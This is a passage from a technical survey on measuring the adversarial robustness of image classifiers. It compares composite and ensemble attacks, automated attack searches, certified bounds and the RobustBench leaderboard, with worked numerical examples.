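With the same computation, the searched sequence reduced accuracy by 0.40 points more than the ensemble did. This comparison is close to the ensemble control, but the ensemble ran a multi-targeted attack, PGD, and PGD with another loss, while the sequence ran the multi-targeted attack twice and then PGD with the other loss. Part of the 0.40 points may therefore come from the choice of attacks, not from chaining them.

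Mao and colleagues also report that longer sequences of attacks were stronger. More computation alone does not explain this. The best single attack took 100 multi-targeted steps, or 900 gradient evaluations. The two-attack sequence reduced accuracy further with only 550 evaluations, from 50 multi-targeted steps and 100 ordinary ones.

This sequence lowered accuracy by 0.07 to 0.68 points more than AutoAttack did on all seven CIFAR-10 defences in their main comparison. They searched for it on only one of the seven models, using 4,000 training images, and applied it unchanged to the others. The gain therefore doesn't depend on fitting the sequence to each model or to the test images.

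The 800 gradient evaluations exclude the compute used to find the sequence. The genetic algorithm started with 20 sequences and added 10 in each of 40 generations, about 420 in all, and took three GPU-days. An attacker who reuses the sequence on many models needs only one search, but an evaluator who runs a new search for every model uses that much compute each time.

To control for the search, Mao and colleagues drew 100 random sequences and kept the best, which left robust accuracy at 52.09%. The best single attack did better, so chaining attacks at random did not help. This control tests random sequences within the old set, not random inputs from a larger one. It also took only 8 hours, so its computation was not matched. Bayesian optimisation ran for five GPU-days, longer than the genetic algorithm, and left robust accuracy at 50.02%.

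On ImageNet, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, the attack sequence found on CIFAR-10 reduced one model's accuracy to 38.30%, compared with 40.03% under AutoAttack, and a second model's to 19.41%, compared with 21.54%. Mao and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's larger images and greater number of classes leave more room for better attacks.

The ImageNet evidence is less precise, however. The evaluation is described as using 1,000 images. A single run on that many can only produce multiples of 0.1%, so the 40.03% must be an average over several runs or come from a different number of images. If the two attacks were tested on different random samples of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, more than the 1.7-point gap. The gap would be much harder to explain by chance if both attacks were tested on the same images.

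### Mao and colleagues without a common bound

Without a common budget, the two defences that scored close to 100% against individual attacks on bird and bicycle photographs fell to about 0% against composed ones. The 19 available attacks were 17 image corruptions at the lowest severity, a grid of 125 rotations and shifts, and SPSA, a noise attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs.

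In the two-by-two table, the old set $S$ is the union of everything the single attacks can reach, and the new set $T$ contains the chains. The experiment gives rough values for A on $S$ and B on $T$, but it doesn't run a stronger attack on $S$. All five composed attacks that Mao and colleagues print as examples end with SPSA noise of up to 16/255, so the missing test is a strong white-box attack with that noise budget on the unaltered photographs.

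If accuracy under that attack stayed near 100%, the larger threat model would explain almost the whole fall. If it dropped to nearly zero, the near-perfect score against SPSA would have badly overstated robustness, and the fog and contrast changes would not have been needed to cause the fall. Mao and colleagues conclude that the defences are "severely overfitting to the single test attackers", but a defence can overfit in this way and still have a correct score on the single attacks.

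Their introduction has a similar gap. They report that a spatial attack followed by FGSM had a 26% higher error rate than an ensemble of the two, but don't say whether this means 26 percentage points or a 26% relative increase. If the ensemble had a 50% error rate, the chain's would be 76% under the first reading and 63% under the second.

The spatial attack rotates and shifts the image, and FGSM then adds noise to the result. An image that needs both changes lies outside the sets that the two attacks search separately, so finding one is not evidence that the ensemble missed a failure. The ensemble may still have missed failures inside those sets, because FGSM takes only one step. Running PGD with many steps on the original images, and using a finer grid of rotations, would measure B on the union set. The remaining difference between the ensemble and the chain would then be the measured enlargement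 effect.

Mao and colleagues attribute the advantage of chaining attacks to better starting points, which can improve the search within a norm ball. In the spatial example, the final image stays rotated, so the first attack provides both a starting point and a new kind of change.

### Automated searches that keep the set fixed

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) searched for a suitable attack on each of 24 defences while keeping that defence's $\ell_\infty$ budget fixed. The search could choose the attack algorithm, its settings and its loss function. It could also remove a layer from a copy of the model, or replace the layer's gradient with an approximation, to make the copy easier to attack. The altered image still had to fool the original model.

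The discovered attacks lowered the accuracy of ten defences by 3.0 to 50.8 points more than AutoAttack did. On five leading adversarially trained models, the difference was at most 0.08 points. Better search can gain much more against unusual defences, such as those that add random changes or try to detect altered images. An evaluator should not assume that AutoAttack has found nearly every failure in $S$, especially for these defences.

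The discovered attacks run in sequence, but each starts from the original image, and the run stops at the first success. This makes them ensembles rather than composite attacks, so the results show the value of adapting the attack to the defence, not of chaining operations.

More computation greatly reduced the measured accuracy of one defence. AutoAttack left 64.91% accuracy in 157 minutes. With a limit of a few seconds per image, the discovered attack left 63.56% in 100 minutes. With a limit of 30 seconds, the search found an attack that left 17.70% but took 2,280 minutes to run. The perturbation set was the same throughout, so AutoAttack's figure was at least 47 points too high. An evaluator who added a new operation and more computation together could easily have attributed this fall to the new operation.

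Search time also affects the speed comparison. On the strongest adversarially trained model, the discovered attack took 226 minutes against AutoAttack's 818, but finding it had taken another 761 minutes. The standard deviation between independent runs was below 0.2 points, so differences as small as the 0.07 points in the table for Mao and colleagues may fall within that variation.

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) builds 576 attacks, 568 of them new, by combining interchangeable parts: four loss functions, three ways of weighting pixels, three norms, four optimisers, an optional random start and an optional change of variables. The paper plots accuracy against the budget consumed for each attack, then ranks the attacks by the area between each one's curve and the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget.

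If the budget is a norm, such a plot shows the effects of both better search and a larger set. At a fixed budget, all the attacks search the same ball, so a vertical gap between two curves comes from a difference in search. The change along the lowest curve as the budget grows is the measured effect of enlarging the set.

Sheatsley and colleagues can also include computing time in the budget:

$$B=\|\delta\|_p+\theta\,t$$

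Here $\delta$ is the change to the input, $t$ is the time needed to find it, and $\theta$ sets how much time matters. For $\theta>0$, two attacks with equal budgets no longer search the same ball. With $\theta=1$, a change of norm 0.1 that takes 0.2 units of time uses as much of the budget as an instant change of norm 0.3. The combined budget is useful for an attacker in a hurry, but an evaluator who wants to distinguish better search from a larger set should limit the norm and the time separately.

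The ranking also does not depend on a single target accuracy. When Sheatsley and colleagues compared the norm needed to push accuracy below 1% on MNIST, the best new attacks needed 41% less than the best existing attack for $\ell_0$, 50% less for $\ell_2$ and 8% less for $\ell_\infty$. Two known $\ell_2$ attacks, DeepFool and FAB, cut accuracy sharply with almost no change to the image, but ranked 136th and 137th by this measure because they never reached 1%. Sheatsley and colleagues criticise this "race to 0 % accuracy".

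More recent work uses language models to write the attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can break published defences against adversarial examples. One agent's attack reduced a defence's accuracy from 84.6% to 0.7%, while another's reduced it only to 83.8%, so an agent's failure is weak evidence that a defence is robust. An evaluator would have to check that both agents' images obey the same limit before attributing the difference to better search. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents developed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, with the length of the added text and the number of FLOPs held fixed.

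### When the split misleads

Some defences mask gradients, so the gradient doesn't lead an attack towards failures that exist nearby. This can make a larger set look necessary. Yao and colleagues tested one network whose accuracy under AutoAttack was 5.15%. With image compression and a layer that distorts the output probabilities, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 15.27%, so its robustness seemed to have tripled. Their search found an attack that removed the distorting layer from its copy of the model and lowered accuracy to 5.24%.

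Suppose an evaluator had stopped at 15.27%, added rotations, and found that a composite attack left 5%. The split would have attributed about 10 points to the larger set, although nearly all of those images could already be made to fail within the old one. A rotation can also move an image to a point where the gradient is informative again, so that the composite attack's success appears to come from the rotation itself.

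AutoAttack includes one method that uses no gradients but still missed these failures. The evaluator should therefore also try attacking a simplified copy of the model and using other loss functions before enlarging the set. Automatic checks can help decide when these extra attacks are needed. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that its check flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to have masked gradients, a small sample.

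The best attack on a small set may not be the best on a larger one. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) tests models that label every pixel. One attack was clearly best when small changes were enough to reach the target error, but others did better when larger changes were needed. Using the same attack for both cells can therefore underestimate the enlargement effect. The evaluator can run several attacks on each set and keep every success, first with the same computation limit for each set and then with a higher limit for $T$.

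Differences between the two sets are hard to measure when accuracy is near zero. If B leaves 1% accuracy on $S$, the larger set can lower it by at most 1 more point, even if it contains far more failures per image. Repeating the test with smaller budgets keeps accuracy higher, so a difference can show.

Attacks that are too weak for a model cause the same problem. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested black-box attacks on an ordinary network and a robust one with the same architecture. Two of the attacks, Admix and LGV, succeeded on 99.95% and 90.11% of images against the ordinary network, but on only 2.54% and 1.33% against the robust one, so the gap between them shrank from about 10 points to about one.

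### Certified accuracy as a lower bound

Certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the model is right and has a certificate, limits how much failures that the attacks missed could change the split. Write $\mathrm{cert}(S)$ and $\mathrm{cert}(T)$ for the certified accuracies. The true enlargement effect then satisfies

$$\mathrm{cert}(S)-\mathrm{acc}_B(T)\;\le\;\mathrm{RA}(S)-\mathrm{RA}(T)\;\le\;\mathrm{acc}_B(S)-\mathrm{cert}(T)$$

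In the invented example, suppose the certified accuracies are 41% on $S$ and 12% on $T$. The enlargement effect is then between $41-30=11$ and $48-12=36$ points, and the old figure of 52% was between 4 and 11 points too high. Whenever certified accuracy on the old set exceeds measured accuracy on the new one, part of the fall must be an enlargement effect, even if someone finds a better attack on the old set.

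Ordinary norm certificates rarely help with changes in rotation or colour because, as *TSS* (2020) explains, these changes have large norms. *TSS* instead generalises randomized smoothing, in which a new classifier answers according to how the original model classifies many randomly altered copies of the input. For colour or rotation, the copies vary in brightness or angle, not just in pixel noise. If one class wins by a large enough margin among the copies, a limited change in brightness or angle can't alter the new classifier's answer.

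Suppose brightness shifts never push a pixel to pure black or white, and the random shifts used for smoothing follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the original model gives the right answer under these random shifts with probability at least $p>\tfrac12$, the smoothed classifier's answer can't change for any shift smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

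*General Lipschitz* (2023) obtains such a lower bound by sampling altered copies and applying the Clopper–Pearson test, a standard confidence bound for a proportion. If the model is right on all 1,000 copies and the test allows an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 99.2%. With $\sigma=0.1$, the certified brightness shift is about 0.24. The certificate relies on a random sample, so it holds with high confidence but not certainty.

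*General Lipschitz* covers compositions of several changes, provided they are resolvable. A change is resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with another setting. For example, brightness shifts of 0.1 and 0.2 add up to one shift of 0.3. Two rotations of a digital image, however, don't exactly match a single rotation, because each rotation estimates new pixel values from neighbouring pixels. *GSmooth* (2022) notes that earlier smoothing methods were limited to simple changes with this kind of mathematical structure, and aims to extend them.

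A certificate for a smoothed classifier does not apply to the original model, so to use the inequality above, the evaluator must also attack the smoothed classifier, using the same images and perturbation sets.

Certified results for geometric changes vary widely. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) certified 50% of inputs from Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, against rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. Methods without smoothing analyse the network's calculations directly. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) reports significant results on TinyImageNet for networks not specifically trained against geometric changes, and *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) allows several transformations to affect several objects in one image.

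A robust model can have low certified accuracy if the proof method is too weak. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) certifies networks against camera movements. As the permitted range of sideways camera rotation widened, the certified share of MNIST images fell from 76% to zero. Some of this fall may occur because the wider range includes more rotations that fool the network, but proofs also become less precise over wide ranges.

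The usual remedy is to divide the range into smaller intervals and certify each separately. A range from -10 to 10 degrees might become 20 one-degree intervals, and an image counts as certified only if the proof succeeds on all of them. This takes more computation but can raise the lower bound without changing the model or the perturbation set.

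## A worked example with six image changes

Hsiung and colleagues released their composite attack in 2022 and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023. Their results are a useful test case because they include a perturbation set that grows one operation at a time, several searches of the same set, and a defence that trains on it.

### Which images the attack can reach

The attack combines faint pixel noise with five semantic changes, meaning changes of colour, lighting or position that leave a natural-looking picture. The *Supplementary Material* by Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues gives the intervals:

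| Change | Effect | Interval | Setting with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | shifts every colour around the colour wheel | −180° to 180° | 0° |
| Saturation | multiplies the strength of the colours | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1 |
| Contrast | multiplies every pixel value | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1 |
| Brightness | adds one amount to every pixel value | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 |
| Rotation | turns the image | −10° to 10° | 0° |
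| $\ell_\infty$ noise | changes each pixel value separately | up to 8/255 (4/255 on ImageNet) | 0 |

Every interval includes a setting with no effect, so the full set contains the ordinary noise ball around the original image, which AutoAttack searches.

The published algorithm centres the $\ell_\infty$ ball on the image that the noise step receives, which is the original only if the noise comes first. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 and the noise budget is 8 levels. Adding 51 levels and then multiplying by 1.3 raises the pixel to 196, and the noise can raise it to 204. The pixel has moved 104 levels, 13 times the noise budget. If the noise comes first, a later contrast change can stretch the 8 levels of noise to 10.4.

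The hue interval covers the whole colour wheel, so a shift can change the true class of some images. For example, ImageNet has a class for Granny Smith apples, and a hue shift can turn a green apple red. The printed formula also differs from a true rotation of the wheel, because Hsiung and colleagues write that the attack clips the shifted hue to the range from 0 to 360 degrees. A colour at 300 degrees shifted by 120 would then stop at red, whereas a rotation would take it to yellow. The two versions can produce different images, so researchers should specify which one their code uses when they define the perturbation set.

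### How the attack chooses each setting

The attack adjusts one operation at a time, a method that Hsiung and colleagues call component-wise PGD. For operation $A_k$ with interval $[a_k,b_k]$, it draws a random setting $\delta_k$ and then repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta_k^{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[a_k,b_k]}\Big(\delta_k^{t}+s_k\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta_k^t}L(f(A_k(x;\delta_k^t)),y)\big)\Big),\qquad s_k=\frac{2.5\,(b_k-a_k)}{2T}$$

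Here $x$ is the image the operation receives and $T$ is the number of steps, which is ten in the evaluations. For rotation, the formula gives a step of 2.5 degrees. If the search starts at 3 degrees and the loss keeps rising with the angle, the search tries 5.5, then 8, then 10, where the interval ends. For hue, the step is 45 degrees, so the search can easily skip a narrow range of harmful hues.

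After ten steps, the attack moves on to the next operation. It stops as soon as the model answers wrongly. Hsiung and colleagues report that the success rate falls by about 2% without this early stop. This is presumably because later operations undo some of the errors. Stopping early doesn't enlarge the set, since each remaining operation could have used a setting that leaves the image unchanged.

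### How the attack chooses the order

*Composite-Adv*, the code by Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, offers a fixed, a random or a scheduled order. Trying all 720 orders of six operations would be slow, so the scheduled version learns an order from gradients:

1. The attack keeps a table of weights with one row for each position in the chain and one column for each operation. Every row and every column adds up to 1.
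2. It applies all six operations separately to the original image and averages the six results, using the weights in the first row. It then does the same to the averaged image with the second row, and so on. The last average is the surrogate image.
3. It computes how the loss on the surrogate image changes with each weight, adds these gradients to the weights, and takes the exponential of each entry to make it positive.
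4. It divides the rows and the columns by their sums in turn, for 20 iterations, so that they again add up to about 1.
5. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning items to places, picks the order with the largest total weight.

Suppose there are only two operations, hue and noise, and all four weights start at 0.5. If the gradient is 0.4 for "hue first" and "noise second" and zero for the other two entries, adding it to the weights gives 0.9 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. The exponentials of these values are 2.46 and 1.65, and dividing each by their total gives 0.60 and 0.40. The attack then applies the hue change first.

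The surrogate image usually lies outside the perturbation set, because averaging a rotated picture with an upright one does not produce a rotated picture. This doesn't matter, because the attack uses the surrogate only to choose the order of the image changes. It then runs component-wise PGD on the original image in that order. The scheduling takes at most five rounds.

### Allowing one more change at a time

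On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues added the operations one by one. The table gives the accuracy of two networks with the same architecture, ResNet-50.

| Changes allowed | Standard training | Adversarial training on $\ell_\infty$ noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 62.4% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 38.1% |
| Hue and saturation | 45.8% | 33.9% |
| The above and rotation | 33.4% | 21.9% |
| The above and brightness | 25.8% | 14.4% |
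| The above and contrast | 21.1% | 9.0% |
| All six, including noise | 0.0% | 2.8% |

Under AutoAttack, which uses noise alone, the adversarially trained network kept 28.9% accuracy. The attack in the last row allows the same noise plus other image changes, and accuracy is 26.1 points lower. Almost all of this difference must be an enlargement effect, because the composite attack searches for noise with plain PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack. With 20 steps, PGD alone left accuracy at 33.5%. A better search of the noise ball might lower the 28.9% a little. On two other ImageNet models, Mao and colleagues lowered accuracy about two points further than AutoAttack did. A similar drop here would leave about 24 points due to the larger set of allowed changes.

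The smaller accuracy drops in the table are harder to attribute. Adding saturation lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, but the composite attack can also search the hue again in each round. Some of the drop may therefore come from hue failures that the hue-only search missed because it used 45-degree steps. An evaluator could check this by testing every whole-degree hue shift, which takes only 360 model evaluations per image.

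Hsiung and colleagues don't report results for an ensemble of the six single attacks, but their CIFAR-10 figures put an upper limit on its attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that an attack turns into errors. Against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, that rate was 19.3% for hue, 2.6% for saturation, 9.3% for rotation, 11.7% for brightness, 8.4% for contrast and 43.4% for AutoAttack.

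These rates add up to 94.7%, which is the most the ensemble could reach, and only if no two attacks broke the same image. The scheduled composite attack reached 95.8%, so it must have broken some images that none of the attacks broke alone. The real gap between the composite attack and the ensemble is probably much wider, because several attacks are likely to break the same vulnerable images. On ImageNet, the rates add up to more than 100%, so their sum doesn't limit what the ensemble could reach.

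### Searching the same six changes in different ways

The CIFAR-10 experiments also compare searches of a fixed set, which allows all six changes in any order. The network is again the adversarially trained ResNet-50, and the figures are attack success rates.

| Search | Random order | Scheduled order |
|---|---|---|
| All settings adjusted jointly | 57.7% | 72.0% |
| One operation at a time | 87.6% | 95.8% |

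All the differences in this table are search gains. With one operation at a time, the network kept 10.8% accuracy under random orders and 3.7% under scheduled ones. The joint search's 72.0% success rate corresponds to about 24% accuracy, so an evaluator who used only that search would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 20 points.

The joint search even did worse than a simple attack on a much smaller set. Noise alone fooled the CIFAR-10 network with standard training on every image, but the joint search with random orders, which could use the same noise, fooled it on only 80.7%. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that adjusting many settings at once makes the optimisation harder. Computation may matter too, because the joint search computes 10 gradients if it also takes ten steps per round, while the component-wise search computes up to 60. Laidlaw and Feizi's joint attack improved a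 great deal when they ran it for longer.

Hsiung and colleagues repeated the comparison of random and scheduled orders ten times and found lower accuracy under scheduled orders for every model ($p<0.001$). The 7.1-point gap therefore isn't due to chance, but extra attempts might explain part of it. The printed algorithm can reshuffle a random order between rounds, but the evaluation settings give the five-round limit only for scheduling. If the random version ran for one round, the scheduled version had up to five times as many attempts. Running five random orders per image and counting a success if any of them fools the model would show how much the learned order itself contributes.

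They also compared component-wise PGD with a grid search over the five semantic changes in one fixed order. PGD succeeded more often and took much less computation. A grid with ten values per change needs $10^5=100{,}000$ combinations, while PGD with ten steps per change and five random starts needs 250 steps.

### If the threat model fixes the order

Attacks with random and scheduled orders search the same set only because the attacker may choose any order. By contrast, one panel in the *CARBEN* demonstration always applies noise first, then hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. If a robustness claim covered only that order, errors found by applying noise later would count against the claim only if the stated order could produce the same images, and would otherwise be an enlargement effect.

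In one example from Hsiung and colleagues, an adversarially trained network recognised a warplane when the noise came first. It failed when the noise came after the changes of hue, saturation and rotation. They also tested pairs of operations on ImageNet, with these success rates against the adversarially trained network:

| Semantic change | Change, then noise | Noise, then change |
|---|---|---|
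| Hue | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| Saturation | 52.4% | 49.1% |
| Rotation | 60.6% | 52.5% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 50.9% |
| Contrast | 58.2% | 48.8% |

Putting the noise last worked better in all five cases, but this doesn't prove that it reaches more harmful images. A brightness shift adds the same amount to every pixel, so adding noise before or after it gives the same image, except where a pixel reaches pure black or white. Since the two orders reach nearly the same set of images, most of the 5.6-point gap probably comes from the search. An attack that adds noise last can fit thousands of values to the shifted image, while one that adds it first fits them to the unshifted image and then has only the brightness value to adjust.

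An evaluator who has to test "noise, then brightness" can use this by searching in the reverse order, then applying the noise and brightness shift found by that search in the stated order. Any image that still fools the model is a valid success. For changes that don't commute with noise, the evaluator needs a strong search within the stated order before attributing the rest of the gap to a larger set.

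### Training on the same six changes

Generalized adversarial training, the defence by Hsiung and colleagues, starts from a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ noise and continues training it on images from the composite attack. Training uses seven steps per operation and either random or scheduled orders. The last two columns below show the ResNet-50 networks' accuracy under scheduled attacks.

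| Dataset | Trained against | No attack | Noise (AutoAttack) | Five semantic changes | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 87.0% | 49.2% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | All six, random order | 82.3% | 38.7% | 66.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | All six, scheduled order | 82.1% | 41.9% | 66.6% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet | Noise | 62.4% | 28.9% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | All six, random order | 60.0% | 20.9% | 38.9% | 11.8% |

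On CIFAR-10, training with scheduled orders raised accuracy by 45 points under the five semantic changes and by 18 points under all six. It lowered accuracy by 7 points under noise alone and by 5 points on unaltered images. Training with random orders lowered accuracy under noise by 10.5 points. A user who expects only pixel noise would be better off with the older network.

The defence trains on the same six changes and intervals that the test uses, while the noise-trained networks had no adversarial training against hue shifts or rotations. Training this way is legitimate when the threat is known, but it means the comparison mostly measures the benefit of training on the right set. The comparison can't show that generalized adversarial training is better than another method trained on the same six changes.

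One control in the *Supplementary Material* comes closer to testing the method. Hsiung and colleagues applied random semantic changes to the CIFAR-10 training images, then ran ordinary adversarial training on them. They started from a larger network already trained against noise with TRADES. Accuracy under the five semantic changes rose from 8.1% to 47.5%, compared with 67.8% for generalized adversarial training with random orders. Under all six changes, it rose from 1.5% to 9.8%, compared with 20.1%. Random changes thus gave about two thirds of generalized adversarial training's gain under the five changes and nearly half under all six.

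Harder training images may not explain all of the remaining gain, because the loss function also matters. For the control, Hsiung and colleagues cite the paper that introduced TRADES, which suggests that they used its loss. Their main defence uses the loss from Mądry and colleagues. When they trained the defence with the TRADES loss, it kept 34.0% under the five changes and 5.0% under all six, less than the control.

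The accuracies for all six changes are probably too high, since the composite attack uses ten steps of PGD for the noise. The CIFAR-10 network trained with scheduled orders kept 46.6% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but 41.9% under AutoAttack. An evaluator could get a tighter estimate than 21.8% by running AutoAttack on images that have already gone through harmful semantic changes.

On most combinations of attacks, the defence beats the other networks Hsiung and colleagues tested. But on ImageNet it still misclassifies 88% of the images under all six changes, although they write in their abstract that it can be robust to "any combination" of the attacks.

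### What the rank correlations compare

Hsiung and colleagues also tested whether models rank in the same order under AutoAttack and the composite attack. They took the top ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robustness to noise, and computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. They report correlations of 0.36 between AutoAttack and the random-order attack, 0.38 between AutoAttack and the scheduled attack, and 0.16 between the random-order and scheduled attacks.

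*CARBEN* labels two of these numbers differently. It gives 0.16 as the correlation between AutoAttack and the five semantic changes, and 0.38 as the correlation between AutoAttack and all six changes. The labels matter most for the 0.16. If it compares random and scheduled orders, two searches of the same set barely agree on which models are more robust, so the composite ranking depends heavily on the search. Under *CARBEN*'s label, the number doesn't measure how much the ranking depends on the search.

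For ten models, the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{10\,(10^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places that model $i$ moves between the two rankings. A value of 0.38 means that a model typically moves about three places. With so few models, a small change in the data can have a large effect. If two rankings are identical except that the first and last models trade places, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.02.

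A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.38 runs from −0.3 to 0.8, so ten models are too few to tell whether the two rankings are nearly unrelated or fairly similar in general. Choosing the top ten also tends to lower the correlation, because these models all score well under AutoAttack and small differences can decide their order. Accuracies near zero under the composite attack would lower it for the same reason.

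Hsiung and colleagues conclude that evaluations limited to norm balls may be "incomplete and biased". Their correlations suggest such evaluations are incomplete, since a ranking under noise may not predict a ranking under six changes. But the correlations don't show a bias in AutoAttack's results for noise, because the composite attack measures accuracy on a different set.

### The CARBEN leaderboard and the case for wider sets

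*CARBEN* also has a leaderboard, which ranks models by their accuracy under all six changes and lists their accuracy under AutoAttack and the five semantic changes beside it. These were the top three CIFAR-10 entries in 2022:

| Model | Noise (AutoAttack) | Five semantic changes | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized adversarial training | 41.92% | 70.33% | 21.70% |
| Training with generated images, smaller network | 56.85% | 22.21% | 6.56% |
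| Training with generated images, larger network | 66.10% | 17.37% | 4.88% |

The order is reversed under AutoAttack. The first entry was trained on a different set of changes from the other two, so its lead is unsurprising. Comparing the two models trained with generated images is more informative. The larger one is 9 points better under noise but 5 points worse under the semantic changes, so more robustness to noise did not bring more robustness to changes of colour and position.

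*CARBEN* supports wider sets with examples from ordinary photography. Adjusting a camera's aperture changes the brightness of a picture, and a filter on the lens changes its hue and saturation. An evaluation limited to faint noise covers none of these changes. This is a good reason to test them, but it supports some of the six intervals better than others. For example, a coloured filter tints a picture, whereas the hue attack can swap all its reds and cyans.

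An aperture setting also doesn't depend on the model's weak points, whereas the attack searches for the most harmful brightness and then adds noise that fits it. Accuracy under random shifts of brightness and colour would be more relevant for a camera in normal use. Accuracy under all six changes measures robustness to an adversary who can edit the picture after the camera has taken it.

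## Comparing defences tested on different perturbation sets

Papers often test their defences on different perturbation sets, so the defence with the higher published accuracy isn't necessarily more robust. The conclusions a reader can draw depend on whether one set contains the other.

### When one set contains the other

*S2O* (2026), which regularises a network's weights during adversarial training, tests CIFAR-10 models on two unions of norm balls. The smaller union, $S$, has budgets of 2/255 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$. The larger, $T$, has budgets of 8/255, 1.5 and 12 for the same norms. Each ball in $S$ fits inside the ball of the same norm in $T$, so $T$ contains $S$.

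Suppose one paper reports 40% for defence P on $S$, and another reports 45% for defence Q on $T$ (both figures are invented). If these were the exact robust accuracies on the same test images, Q would be more robust on both sets:

$$\mathrm{RA}(Q,S)\ge\mathrm{RA}(Q,T)=45\%>40\%=\mathrm{RA}(P,S)\ge\mathrm{RA}(P,T)$$

If defence P had 45% robust accuracy on $S$ and defence Q had 40% on $T$, we couldn't rank them, because Q's lower accuracy could be entirely due to $T$ being larger than $S$.

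Even the conclusion in Q's favour is uncertain when the figures come from attacks, which give only upper bounds on robust accuracy. Q's true robust accuracy might be 30% if the attack was too weak to find the other failures. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) notes errors of this size: AutoAttack lowered the published accuracy of eight out of 49 defences by more than 30 points. A better attack on P, however, could only widen Q's lead.

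The reader therefore needs a lower bound on accuracy only for Q. If Q had a certified accuracy of 41% on $T$, it would be more robust than P on both sets, and stronger attacks could not change that.

### When the sets only overlap

Suppose defence P keeps 50% accuracy on the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 and defence Q keeps 70% on the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5. The balls overlap, but neither contains the other, so even if both figures are exact, they don't show which defence is more robust on either ball.

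The two accuracies also don't determine which defence is more robust on the overlap or the union of the perturbation sets. On the overlap, P's robust accuracy is at least 50% and Q's is at least 70%, so P's could be higher. On the union, 50% and 70% are upper bounds instead, so Q's could be lower than P's.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019, revised 2023) includes two ImageNet results that show why comparing defences across different perturbation sets can be misleading. Both networks are ResNet-50s, one trained against $\ell_\infty$ noise and the other against $\ell_2$ noise. The first kept 38.9% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ noise of up to 4/255, and the second kept 39.7% under an attack that changes the frequency values JPEG uses to store an image.

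The $\ell_2$-trained network kept only 34.1% under the noise attack, and the $\ell_\infty$-trained network kept only 6.9% under the JPEG attack. A reader who saw only the two earlier figures might think the networks equally robust.

### RobustBench: one set and one attack suite

The simplest remedy is to test every defence on the same perturbation set with the same attacks. RobustBench, the public leaderboard from Croce and colleagues, does this separately for $\ell_\infty$ noise, $\ell_2$ noise and common image corruptions such as blur. It uses the usual noise budgets on CIFAR-10 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 on ImageNet. For corruptions, it runs no attack and averages accuracy over corruption types and severities.

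The maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves. They accept only models that meet three conditions:

- The gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- The model has no random component.
- The model doesn't solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image.

Croce and colleagues explain that defences that break these rules often make attacks fail without becoming much more robust. The rules make scores more reliable but leave some defences without a score.

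Each entry also needs a public paper and the model's trained parameters, which the developers may share privately. If the developers run AutoAttack themselves, the maintainers can temporarily list a model without its parameters, but they mark the result as unverified.

A fixed attack suite can still miss failures, so RobustBench accepts results from stronger attacks adapted to a particular defence. It lists the AutoAttack accuracy and the lowest known accuracy in separate columns. AutoAttack warns users when the gradient-free Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have run. An attack with less information should not do better, so such a drop suggests that the gradients are misleading.

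Croce and colleagues describe one such model, whose developers had reported 52.4% accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one reduced it to 7.40%.

By 2021, RobustBench contained more than 120 evaluations. The leading CIFAR-10 model for $\ell_\infty$ noise kept 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its lowest known accuracy was 66.56%.

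### Is RobustBench representative?

Croce and colleagues warn that a good RobustBench score does not guarantee safety in real use, because norm-bounded noise and common corruptions may not represent all realistic threats. Results from Kaufmann and colleagues support this. A ConvNeXt V2 network with 0.0% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ noise averaged 19.2% under eight other attacks, while the $\ell_\infty$-trained ResNet-50 averaged 10.0% under the same eight. The networks differ in design and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise training, but it shows that networks can rank differently under noise than under other attacks.

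Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong because its changes are easy to detect. They trained a detector on frequency patterns in the network's internal activations and counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and escaped detection:

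$$\text{success under detection}=\text{success rate}\times\text{share of altered images that the detector misses}$$

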